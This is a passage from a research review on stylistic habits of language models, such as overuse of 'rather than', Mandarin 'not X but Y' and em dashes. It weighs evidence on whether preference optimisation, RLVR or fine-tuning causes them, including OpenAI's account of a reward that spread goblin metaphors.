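UltraFeedback also allows a randomised test. Its developers generated about 256,000 answers, adding a randomly chosen principle to each prompt. The principles included helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and verbalised calibration, which told the model to state how confident it was. Because the choice was random, differences in wording between answers written under different principles are effects of those principles. The table gives the odds that an answer uses each pattern, relative to answers written under the helpfulness principle.

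| Pattern | Honesty | Calibration | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| instead of | 1.13 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| not X but Y | 1.34 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| not only X but Y | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

An odds ratio of 1.15 is a small effect. If 10% of answers contained "rather than" under the helpfulness principle, about 11.3% would contain it under honesty. The larger changes under the honesty instruction are in "not X but Y", which corrects a claim and became more common, and "not only X but Y", which amplifies a claim and became less common.

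Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models honest and well calibrated could have encouraged the habit, since naming a stronger claim and rejecting it is an easy way to seem careful. Two results fit this explanation poorly. The instruction to state a confidence level made "rather than" less common, although giving a number may make other signs of caution less necessary. And GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's answers partly on honesty, but its ratings were almost unrelated to the phrase, with an odds ratio of 0.99.

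The answers also came from models of 2023, and an instruction in a prompt may have different effects from a reward during training.

### Declining a stronger claim

The researchers call a use of the phrase a disavowal when the writer tries to seem careful by declining a stronger claim about their own work, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Two language models checked samples of the papers for disavowals, and a use counted only if both identified it as one. None of the 90 uses from 2019 papers were disavowals, compared with 11% of uses in 2026 papers and 28% in papers that GPT-5.6-sol wrote.

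Disavowals also seem to annoy readers. Two of the researchers labelled individual uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate without knowing where they came from. In one set of about 400 uses, the first researcher labelled 52% of the disavowals and 9% of the other uses annoying, and the second labelled 21% and 5% annoying. Both were experienced reviewers who had designed the study, so they may have been unusually alert to the phrase.

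Each annotator found only about one use in ten from 2026 annoying, and they rarely objected to the same ones. But a reader meets the phrase many times. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying the first annotator, a paper with six uses, the median for 2026, has a chance of

$$1-(1-0.115)^6\approx 52\%$$

of containing at least one that does. As with other repeated phrases, no single preference pair shows this cost.

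Disavowals explain only a small part of the increase, though. Without them, the construction would still be more than six times as frequent in the 2026 papers as it was in 2019.

In the study, the models also revised their papers in response to a review by GPT-4o. Disavowals rose from 11% to 23% of uses in the Claude papers and from 6% to 26% in the GPT-6-sol papers. The models may have been qualifying their claims in response to the criticism, or following the revision prompt's instruction to adapt their claims and limitations "honestly" where they couldn't run new experiments.

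Zamaraeva and colleagues predict that suppressing one phrase would shift its function to another. GPT-6-sol's revisions look like an example. In papers with 2026 titles, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. In the Claude papers, however, another contrast replaced "rather than" in only 29 of the 158 sentences that lost it. When "X, not Y" became more common there, the added uses were mostly in new sentences.

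### Unneeded corrections in Mandarin

Chinese readers make similar complaints about *bushi X, ershi Y*. Huxiu's *AI 满篇的“不是……而是……”，我开始不敢写了* (2026) gives the comic example of a user who asks how long to boil an egg and is told that boiling eggs is not waiting for food to cook but precisely managing time and temperature, though nobody had suggested it was just waiting. The article attributes the construction to both human writing in the training data and RLHF, but includes no test of either explanation.

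*Not X, but When* measured the construction in 5,285 answers from five commercial models. It appeared between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely in the models' answers as in a collection of human texts. The human figure is rough because it is based on 38 uses and the people were answering different prompts.

The researchers then asked whether each use was needed. In the sentence "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but the disk", the first half rules out a real possibility if a user has just said that a faster CPU didn't help. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, or the answer has already ruled it out, the first half is accurate but unneeded.

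| Use | Commercial models (307 uses) | People (33 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Unneeded | 52.8% | 33.3% |
| Defective, such as a false correction | 1.3% | 3.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' uses, and people then reviewed its labels. Two people with a background in linguistics independently labelled 100 cases and agreed on 77, so the boundary between needed and unneeded uses is uncertain.

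Unneeded corrections account for only part of the excess. If the shares in the table held for all the answers, the models' needed uses alone would still be about 1.8 to 6.7 times as dense as people's. Perhaps the models' prompts called for more corrections, or some unneeded corrections were labelled as needed.

### Evaluators that ignore the context

To test evaluators, the same researchers made two edited versions of each answer. One changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", and the other kept only Y. Even when the construction was unneeded, three of the five reward models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) scored the original order higher in 68–77% of comparisons, excluding ties. ArmoRM had a weaker preference for the original order, and InternLM2's reward model favoured the reversed order.

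Both versions in that comparison contain the rejected alternative, so the comparison mainly tests word order. Comparing the original with the version that has only Y better tests whether the construction raises reward-model scores at all, although deleting X also removes some content. Among answers with equal scores for general quality, FsfairX, Skywork and ArmoRM scored the original higher in about 69% of comparisons. OffsetBias and InternLM2 did so in close to half.

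AI judges also favoured the construction, whether or not the context called for it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the original 0.632 on average against the version with only Y (0.5 is a tie) when the correction was needed, and 0.630 when nothing in the context had raised X. GPT-6.1-sol's preference was much weaker but equally unaffected by context.

According to one answer, Lionel Messi's World Cup title was not because he had finally won, but because two decades of effort had earned him redemption. Claude judged the sentence slightly odd logically but still preferred it for its passion. Using such a judge to label preference pairs could reward the construction even where it serves no purpose.

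### Genres with too much and too little

How far models depart from human writers may depend on what they are writing. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, uses a classical term for the figure in which speakers correct what they have just said. His Epanorthosis Index for a genre $g$ is

$$\mathrm{EI}_g=\frac{D_g}{H_g}$$

where $D_g$ is the density of such corrections in models' text and $H_g$ their density in human text. He compared three Claude models with human writing in seven genres, counting patterns such as "not X, but Y" and "Not X. Y." The densities below are per 10,000 words.

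| Genre | People | Models | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Boggia concludes that models overuse the figure in speeches and underuse it in informal answers. Only these two gaps were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a correction for testing seven genres.

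The under-use could also be a measurement error. When Boggia checked an Italian detector by hand, 82% of its matches in model text were real corrections, compared with 17% in human text. If the English detector is equally uneven, it greatly overstates the human rate, and every index should be nearly five times higher. The index would then be about 0.8 for informal answers, close to the human rate, and nearly 11 for speeches. The models' own rates still vary widely, from 1.3 in informal answers to 33.5 in speeches, so studies that give models different tasks can reach different results.

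### Two results from the same checkpoints

*Not X, but When* also compared training stages in five families of open models. The Mandarin construction was more frequent after SFT than in the base model in all five. It became more frequent again after DPO in the two families with DPO checkpoints, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Zamaraeva and colleagues had three checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B write papers from 100 of their titles and abstracts, and found no sign that DPO or RLVR increased the use of "rather than".

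| | Zamaraeva and colleagues | *Not X, but When* |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | "rather than" | *bushi X, ershi Y* |
| Task | 100 research papers | 1,061 Chinese prompts |
| Tülu 3, from SFT to DPO | 0.04 to 0.09 per 1,000 words (2019 titles); 0.44 to 0.22 (2026 titles) | up 0.154 per 10,000 characters |
| Odds ratio in Tülu 3's preference data | 1.09 | 0.95 |

Since the Tülu 3 checkpoints are the same, differences in training can't explain the disagreement, but chance might. Across all 100 papers, the SFT checkpoint used "rather than" 23 times and the DPO checkpoint 21 times. By a rough calculation, these counts are consistent with anything from a halving to a rise of about 65%. The Mandarin increase is also small, at about 16 extra uses across all 1,061 answers if they averaged 1,000 characters.

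The earlier Mandarin increases are not robust either. Leaving out answers that hit the length limit reverses the change from base to SFT in OLMo 2, and repetition accounts for much of the increase in another model family, MiMo.

The task probably matters too. The SFT checkpoint used "rather than" about ten times as often with 2026 abstracts as with 2019 ones, which suggests that it was copying phrases from the abstracts in its prompts. If so, the fall after DPO could reflect less copying. With the 2019 titles, the number of papers containing the phrase rose from three to six out of 45 after DPO, then returned to three after RLVR. The rise after DPO is in the same direction as the Mandarin result at that stage, though the numbers are tiny.

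Differences of language and construction don't obviously resolve the conflict. GPT-4o, which judged Tülu 3's preference data, slightly favoured "rather than" but disfavoured "not X but Y", the closer English equivalent of the Mandarin phrase. If a preference against the English form had carried over to Chinese, DPO should have made the Mandarin form rarer.

The Mandarin examples in the data are unlikely to have taught the habit either. Among 271,958 Tülu 3 pairs, 86 chosen answers and 75 rejected ones contained the construction. After adjustment for length and the proportion of Chinese text, the odds ratio was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33) for Tülu 3 and 1.04 (0.84 to 1.29) for OLMo 2. If DPO made the Mandarin construction more common, the cause was probably a broader change, such as a shift towards more emphatic prose.

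In both studies, commercial models used these constructions much more than the open checkpoints did. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the cause is the companies' preference data and training objectives, which outsiders cannot inspect. But the comparison is also between older and newer models. GPT-4o, a commercial model, used "rather than" no more often than human authors did in 2019. In the Mandarin comparison, none of the open checkpoints, including those of DeepSeek's 2024 DeepSeekMath, exceeded 1.41 uses per 10,000 characters, while DeepSeek's recent V4.1 Flash, in the commercial group, reached 8.68. Something that developers changed after 2024 would fit both studies' results just as well as a difference between open and commercial training.

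### The dispute over its origin

One such change is the spread of RLVR, which the writer Eryk Salvaggio suspects is the main cause (*It's Not Just X. It's Y*, Cybernetic Forests, 2026). In his example, two friends try to remember when they saw a strange dog. One says Thursday, the other objects that it wasn't Thursday because he was out of town, and they eventually arrive at Friday. Similar corrections may help a model reach the right answer when it writes out its reasoning, and RLVR then makes the language that led to that answer more probable.

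The timing fits Salvaggio's account. GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol, which reason before they answer, use "rather than" about 20 to 25 times as often as GPT-4o for the 2019 titles and six to eight times as often for the 2026 ones. But OpenAI changed much else between these models. Salvaggio offers no test, and in Tülu 3 the phrase was no more common after RLVR than before. For his account to hold, a correction that helps with a calculation would also have to carry over into finished prose. Comparing checkpoints from before and after RLVR in a model that reasons at length, such as Olmo 3 Think, would test this more directly.

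Boggia thinks RLHF is probably decisive, because raters tend to like confident, emphatic answers. He acknowledges that he inferred this from Juzek and Ward's work on vocabulary, and he did not compare base models with assistants. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist whom Oremus interviewed, also finds it plausible that raters rewarded the construction, because it gives an impression of nuance. The human odds ratios for "rather than" are consistent with this.

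Another theory in Oremus's article is that models, which write one token at a time, choose "not just" after "This is" because it is a safe continuation that postpones the harder choice of how to describe the subject. Base models also write this way, but in the Mandarin study they used the construction less than the SFT models did. Writing one token at a time may therefore make the construction more common, but it can't explain why post-training increased its use.

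Chakrabarty also describes a loop in which models are trained on other models' text and AI judges then reward the same phrasing. This would help explain how the phrasing spread between companies, but not where it began.

In a small experiment by Boggia, SFT almost removed the construction, while DPO did not reduce it. He first trained an open Qwen model with DPO on 570 Italian pairs in which the plain answer was chosen over the emphatic one, and the construction's rate rose slightly, from 60 to 69 per 10,000 words. He then used SFT on 797 plain answers, and the rate fell from 75 to 2. The two runs differed in data and settings, and he reports no significance test, so the experiment doesn't establish that DPO is generally weak. It does show that a few hundred examples can be enough to almost remove the construction, and that a model can learn to rank pairs correctly without changing how it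 writes.

### The retraining that would test it

*Not X, but When* calls for a controlled experiment on preference data. Every run would start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same prompts, mixture of sources and amount of training. Researchers would alter only the pairs that contain the construction, using closely matched edits, and repeat each run with several random seeds.

For example, one run could use the original pairs, and another could use the same pairs with the contrast edited out of the chosen answers. If DPO made the construction more common only in the first run, the contrasts in the chosen answers would be the cause. If DPO made it more common in both runs, the model would be learning it indirectly, from some other quality that raters reward. The researchers would also record separately how many answers contain the construction, how often it recurs within an answer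 and whether the context calls for it.

Tülu 3's data contain so few Mandarin examples that researchers would probably have to add some, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold type. By varying the number, they could find out how strong the preference must be to produce the rates seen in commercial models. Adding an RLVR stage to some of the runs would also test Salvaggio's explanation.

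## What released systems show

Outsiders can't change one part of a commercial assistant's training and retrain it, so they can only study what it writes, unless the developer publishes its own investigation. OpenAI published such an investigation about one odd habit in April 2026.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. The company first saw the pattern after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the numbers alarming at the time. It does not publish the rates from before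 the launch.

Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, mostly in answers that used Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) directed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy answer had about 78 times as many as the average answer without it.

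The prompt explains part of this, because playful answers have more occasion to mention goblins. But mentions had increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the answers with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

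Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general rather than the word itself. OpenAI does not report scoring the same answer with and without its goblin, which would have distinguished these explanations. The word could have spread in either case, as lists did in the earlier example of lists and dates.

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. If the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins had risen from 2% to 10%, the share of other answers mentioning them would have risen from about 0.02% to 0.1%. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, as the theory of spreading traits would predict.

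Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a second way for tics to spread. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples in later training, so a tic that a reward has made common can end up in the next model's training data. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

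OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and other creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. When employees noticed the goblins in Codex, OpenAI added a prompt instruction against mentioning them.

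This is the best-documented link between a reward and a verbal habit in a commercial model, because OpenAI could inspect the scores from its own training. But the company does not report testing the link by retraining a model without the Nerdy reward, so some of the growth outside that personality could have come from recycled answers or from another reward. It also does not say how much each route contributed to the mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5.

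The reward was also built to produce a particular personality. The case shows that a reward can change a model's vocabulary well beyond the setting it was meant for. It is not evidence that ordinary preference pairs, collected to make answers more helpful, caused any other habit.

### How far a persona's habit spreads

The goblins inspired an outside experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026). In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, they fine-tuned two small open models to mention goblins in answers to all sorts of questions. They trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, then tested every copy under the other prompts too. They did the same for three other behaviours, producing 120 fine-tuned models in all.

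How far the habit of mentioning goblins spread to other prompts varied widely with the training prompt. Copies that learned it under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under most other prompts. But after training under a playful prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under the others.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by the distance between a prompt and the model's default persona. They fed 10,000 web texts to the original model under each prompt, averaged its activations at the last token, and measured the distance from each average to the average without a system prompt. The greater the distance, the more the habit stayed confined to the prompt under which the model had learned it. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

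The result for the playful prompt is compatible with OpenAI's account, in which a habit learned under a playful persona spread to everything else, because the two use different measures. OpenAI reports proportional growth, while *The Persona Hierarchy Model* subtracts one rate from the other. In OpenAI's case, mentions of goblins remained far more common in answers from the Nerdy persona, so by the paper's measure they had mostly stayed in that persona too. The experiment is still only a rough guide to what happened in ChatGPT, because its small models learned by imitation, while OpenAI's model learned the habit from a reward.

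The experiment makes the second route more plausible. If OpenAI reused answers with goblins as SFT examples under an ordinary prompt, the model would have learned the habit close to its default persona, where it spreads most easily. That would help explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures so often without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI does not say which prompts accompanied those examples.

### Counting habits across versions

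Most habits come with no such history, and outsiders can only count them. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the digital marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 10,000 articles on the same topics from each of nine models. A "tell" is a word, short phrase or frame (a pattern with gaps) that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers, after adjustment for the amount of text. Rare expressions are excluded. Claude Opus 5, for example, used the frame "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often as people did.

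Druck found nearly 13,000 tells, and 65% of them were specific to a single developer's models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as the human writers, which fits the rise of "rather than" in research papers. Claude Opus 5 made "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often and favoured formal transitions such as "furthermore".

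The habits that readers know best are getting weaker. The study tracked 11 of them, and their average strength fell by 21% to 50% over successive versions, depending on the developer. Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 a week after the study appeared, and Graphite's *AI Tells: Opus 5.5 Update* (2026) repeated the comparison. The table combines its results with figures from the first study and from Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026).

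| Measure | People | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tells | – | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |
| Distance from human word use | – | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Mannered-prose score (0–100) | 6.65 | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |

The second row compares how often each model uses each word with how often people do. Mannered prose is Anthropic's term for using metaphor and flourish instead of direct statement. Claude Opus 5 assigned the mannered prose scores, including those for its own writing, so they reflect one model's judgement.

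The three measures rank the models differently. Of the three models, Astra has the plainest prose, but its word choice is the least like a human's. Whether a model now writes "more like a person" therefore depends on which measure is used. OpenAI's models have moved away from human word use, from 0.101 in GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 in Astra, while Anthropic's have moved towards it.

The number of tells is the weakest of the three measures. A phrase that drops from 100 times the human rate to three times still counts as one tell, so the total can stay the same while the most overused phrases become much less common. A single habit can also produce several tells. Opus 5.5 often announces that something is important, and "this matters", "why _ matters" and "matters most" all count separately. The articles in each model's sample also come from that model alone, answering one fixed prompt, whereas the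 human articles come from many authors. This method would probably find many tells in 10,000 articles by a single columnist too.

### What the missing em dashes imply

Franzen reports that the em dash rate in Graphite's articles fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words for Claude Opus 5 to 0.015 for Opus 5.5, or about one em dash in 67,000 words.

Opus 5 had used em dashes about as often as people do, so making Claude's prose more human in general should have left the rate roughly unchanged. The fall to almost zero looks more like the result of a measure aimed at the em dash itself, such as a penalty during training or a filter on the example answers. Druck told Franzen that he suspects developers test for well-known signs of AI writing and try to remove them, but he calls this a guess, and the study contains no evidence about training.

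Whatever the method, the total number of tells fell by only 4%, and new ones appeared alongside the old. Opus 5.5 wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often, while "is genuinely" became 26 times rarer. OpenAI's models show the same turnover. GPT-5.6 Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. The two models shared only 45% of their combined tells, which implies that Astra had about 1,400 that Sol lacked. Some of these will be phrases that merely moved from just under the threshold of twice the human rate to just over it.

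One reading is that suppressing a habit pushes its function into another phrase, as Zamaraeva and colleagues predicted for "rather than". The em dash gives some chance to check this, because a sentence that loses one needs other punctuation. Arena counted punctuation in answers on its site, and DoNews's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) reports the results:

| Arena's count | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
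| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Average words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Average words per answer | 453 | 481 |

Semicolons also became rarer, so they did not replace the em dashes. The shorter sentences suggest that Opus 5.5 often uses a full stop where Opus 5 would have joined two clauses, a substitution few readers would object to.

However, displacement can't explain most of the turnover. "Can help you" doesn't serve the same function as an em dash, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to suppress "in addition". Many of these changes are probably side effects of new data and new rewards. Developers seem able to remove a habit once they know about it and can detect it automatically, but they seem to have much less control over habits that nobody has complained about yet. OpenAI, for example, did not act on the goblins until they had become conspicuous.

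Developers sometimes announce improvements in style. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of releases up to October 1, 2026, describes a September note in which OpenAI addressed stock terminology, awkward phrasing and low-value detail with side-by-side examples. The review treats such claims as goals and selected demonstrations. They show what a company wants to change, but selected examples are poor evidence of how often a habit occurs.

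### Are the newest models harder to read?

Counts of phrases miss the structure of sentences. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured features that earlier experiments on reading have linked to slower or more effortful comprehension. They include these:

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | the job **you hate** |
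| Verb made from a noun | **calendar** it |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | The whole conversation is **eating** its own tail. |
| Stacked nouns | a **horror movie soundtrack generator** |
| Long dependency | **Bush**, who had narrowly won the election of 2000, **served** two terms. |

The researchers also counted neighbouring pairs of words that never occur in a large reference collection. They tested nine recent commercial or large open models and five smaller open ones. The nine recent models talked to a simulated user, discussing ten topics and fixing bugs in five software projects. All 14 models wrote persuasive essays on seven school assignments.

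All nine recent models used more unattested word pairs than the human texts, and more inanimate subjects with verbs normally used for living things. The human texts were an imperfect match, though. The baseline for the conversations was film subtitles, which rarely explain practical subjects such as mortgages. The baseline for the essays was work by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 18, so a model may use rarer word pairs simply because it writes like an adult.

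Clark and colleagues therefore added a second comparison that keeps the content the same. They had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English. If "calendar it" comes back as "put it on the calendar", a more ordinary wording was available that the model did not use. After the round trip, the recent models' text generally had fewer unattested word pairs, fewer verbs made from nouns and fewer inanimate subjects with such verbs. The effects were smaller in the essays, where the dependencies did not get shorter.

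Translation programs push any prose towards common forms, so they would cause some reduction in human text too. But this alone can't explain why the round trip changed the output of the Llama models and the Olmo 3 base model very little but changed other models' output more. Within the Olmo 3 family, the effect on rare wording grew from the base model to Instruct and again to Think. That points to post-training, though not to a particular stage, because Think and Instruct differ in both their SFT data and their rewards.

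The study shows that recent models use more of the constructions that slowed readers in other experiments, which used different sentences. It did not test readers itself, so it is unknown whether people read these models' answers more slowly or misunderstand them more often. The trend may already have reversed. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the gap was clearly larger than the margin of error. Graphite's lower score for mannered prose also suggests a reversal.

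### A penalty on length

Clark and colleagues suspect that the dense style comes from RLVR, which rewards a right answer however hard it is to read. A limit on length would then favour packing more into fewer words. To see whether such a pressure can change grammar, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, with this reward:

$$R(x,y)=c(x,y)\,f(y)-\lambda n$$

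Here $c$ is 1 if the sentence describes the event correctly, $f$ is 1 if it has the right format, $n$ is its length in tokens and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. Every event had two equally correct descriptions. Most pairs differed in length, for example "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote".

The solution of the RLHF objective predicts this result. A version that is $\Delta$ tokens shorter gets $\lambda\Delta$ more reward, so training to the optimum multiplies its odds by $\exp(\lambda\Delta/\beta)$. With β at 0.04 and λ at 0.1, the highest penalty in the experiment, saving one token multiplies the odds by about 12, so a version that the model used half the time would be used 92% of the time.

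In the experiment, the short versions became more common as the length penalty rose. Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model drop "that" almost every time. It also dropped "that" in constructions this training had not covered, such as "sure that". Among four less closely related constructions, the model's preference changed in only one. "The old house's roof" replaced "the roof of the old house", but only in the runs without a KL penalty.

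In the runs with neither penalty, the model ended up using the short version anywhere from never to always, depending on the random seed, although nothing in the reward favoured either version. A uniform habit can therefore arise by accident. If commercial training sometimes drifts in the same way, some of the tells that come and go between model versions do not reflect any preference. The KL penalty limits such drift, and these runs used a small model on an artificial task, so nobody knows how common it is in practice.

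The experiment shows that a length penalty can compress grammar, but not that developers apply one to the prose users read. The link to RLVR remains speculation, as its proponents say. The result is compatible with the evidence that preference optimisation lengthens answers, because a long answer can still consist of dense sentences. In Arena's count, Opus 5.5's answers grew by 28 words while its sentences became shorter.

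### What happens to people's own writing

Assistants also edit text that people have written. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Each student had written a draft, received an expert's comments and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to compare each model's revision with the student's.

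| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | under 5% | up 57–90% | up 40–87% |
| Pronouns | under 5% | down 40–60% | down 31–56% |

The models made the essays more impersonal and more descriptive, even when instructed to make only necessary corrections. This resembles the noun-heavy style that Reinhart and colleagues found when models continued human texts. It is more striking here because the models were given finished drafts and only had to leave most of the text unchanged.

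Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It dropped the "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but the reversed reason no longer supports that conclusion.

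The researchers also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. About half of those 55 let the model write much of the text. Compared with people without access, these heavy users were 69% more likely to submit an essay that took no side, and they felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice. They were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

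The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong view on money may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, so the model did not necessarily make them neutral. The editing experiment does not have this problem.

If people are satisfied with text that they recognise as unlike their own, preference optimisation based on satisfaction ratings will do little to discourage a model from overwriting their style. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training for approval from a broad public may favour prose that persuades most people, which would explain why the models added both emotional and analytical language. All three models were finished assistants from different companies, and their edits could be similar for other reasons, such as training on similar web text or on one another's answers.

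The study also compared about 9,000 scientific peer reviews for a 2026 conference, all of which a detector attributed entirely to AI, with human reviews of the same papers. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones, and mentioned reproducibility more than twice as often. The human reviewers commented more on clarity. These are differences in content, and they could come from the reviewers' prompts as much as from the models.

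### What stays out of view

Even a careful count describes a service only on the date it was measured, because the model behind it can change without notice. Wu and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company Xiaomi, which released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and replaced it three days later with a version less prone to repetition. The model's name stayed the same for developers who used it through the programming interface. The review also found few matched measurements of the newest releases, so the evidence for a trend often comes from studies that gave different models different tasks.

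The task can affect em dash use as much as the model version does. Opus 5 used 2.9 em dashes per 1,000 words in Graphite's articles and 15.2 in Arena's conversations. Comparing one model's articles with another's conversations could therefore show a fivefold difference caused by the task, not by training.

Successive versions are also a poor substitute for checkpoints. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic may have changed the web text, the SFT examples, the preference pairs, the automatic checks and the written guidelines. Any of these changes could have removed the em dashes, and Anthropic does not release the base model of either version.

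An instruction can also hide a model's habit. OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid mentioning goblins, so an outsider who counted few mentions there could have wrongly concluded that training had removed the habit. In this case users could check, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. They could also have found that the Nerdy prompt made goblins more frequent. But only OpenAI had the training scores needed to learn that a reward had favoured them.

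## Studies that measure form and content together

To test the claim that preference optimisation changes little besides the style of answers, researchers have to measure what the answers assert and how readers act on them, as well as their style. Counting bold type or em dashes doesn't show whether their content has changed.

The weaker version of the claim is that post-training adds little knowledge to the base model, and the stronger version is that post-training does not change the content of answers. Evidence for the weaker version does not establish the stronger one, because a model that has learned no new facts can still change what it tells people, for instance by refusing requests it could have fulfilled.

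### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on only 1,000 example answers, with no preference optimisation. The prompts covered varied subjects, while the answers were uniform in style. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4.

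The LIMA result is good evidence that a base model needs few examples to become a usable assistant. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because crowd workers' choices partly reflect form and because LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models. It also doesn't show what preference optimisation does, since LIMA wasn't trained with it.

A small amount of training can also affect content, including whether a model refuses a request. Thirteen of LIMA's 1,000 training examples answered toxic or malicious requests with a full or partial refusal, and the trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts.

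### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared an assistant with its base model token by token. They had the assistant answer a question, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the assistant had chosen.

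In a comparison of Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or belonged to safety disclaimers. In one answer, the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were all ranked first by the base model. The two models also differed less and less as an answer went on.

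Lin and colleagues then tried to produce an assistant without any further training of the base model. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and as few as three example answers before the user's question. The examples acknowledge the question, list points in detail and close with a summary. With this prompt, strong base models matched or surpassed Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained with SFT, and Llama 2 70B Chat, which was trained with SFT and RLHF.

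URIAL supports the modest version of the claim well, because a prompt of that size can't contain the knowledge needed to answer a thousand varied questions. The token comparison is weaker support for the bold version, for several reasons:

- The base model sees the assistant's answer so far. After "The president in 2006 was George W.", almost any model would continue with "Bush", including one that would have given a different answer if left to itself.
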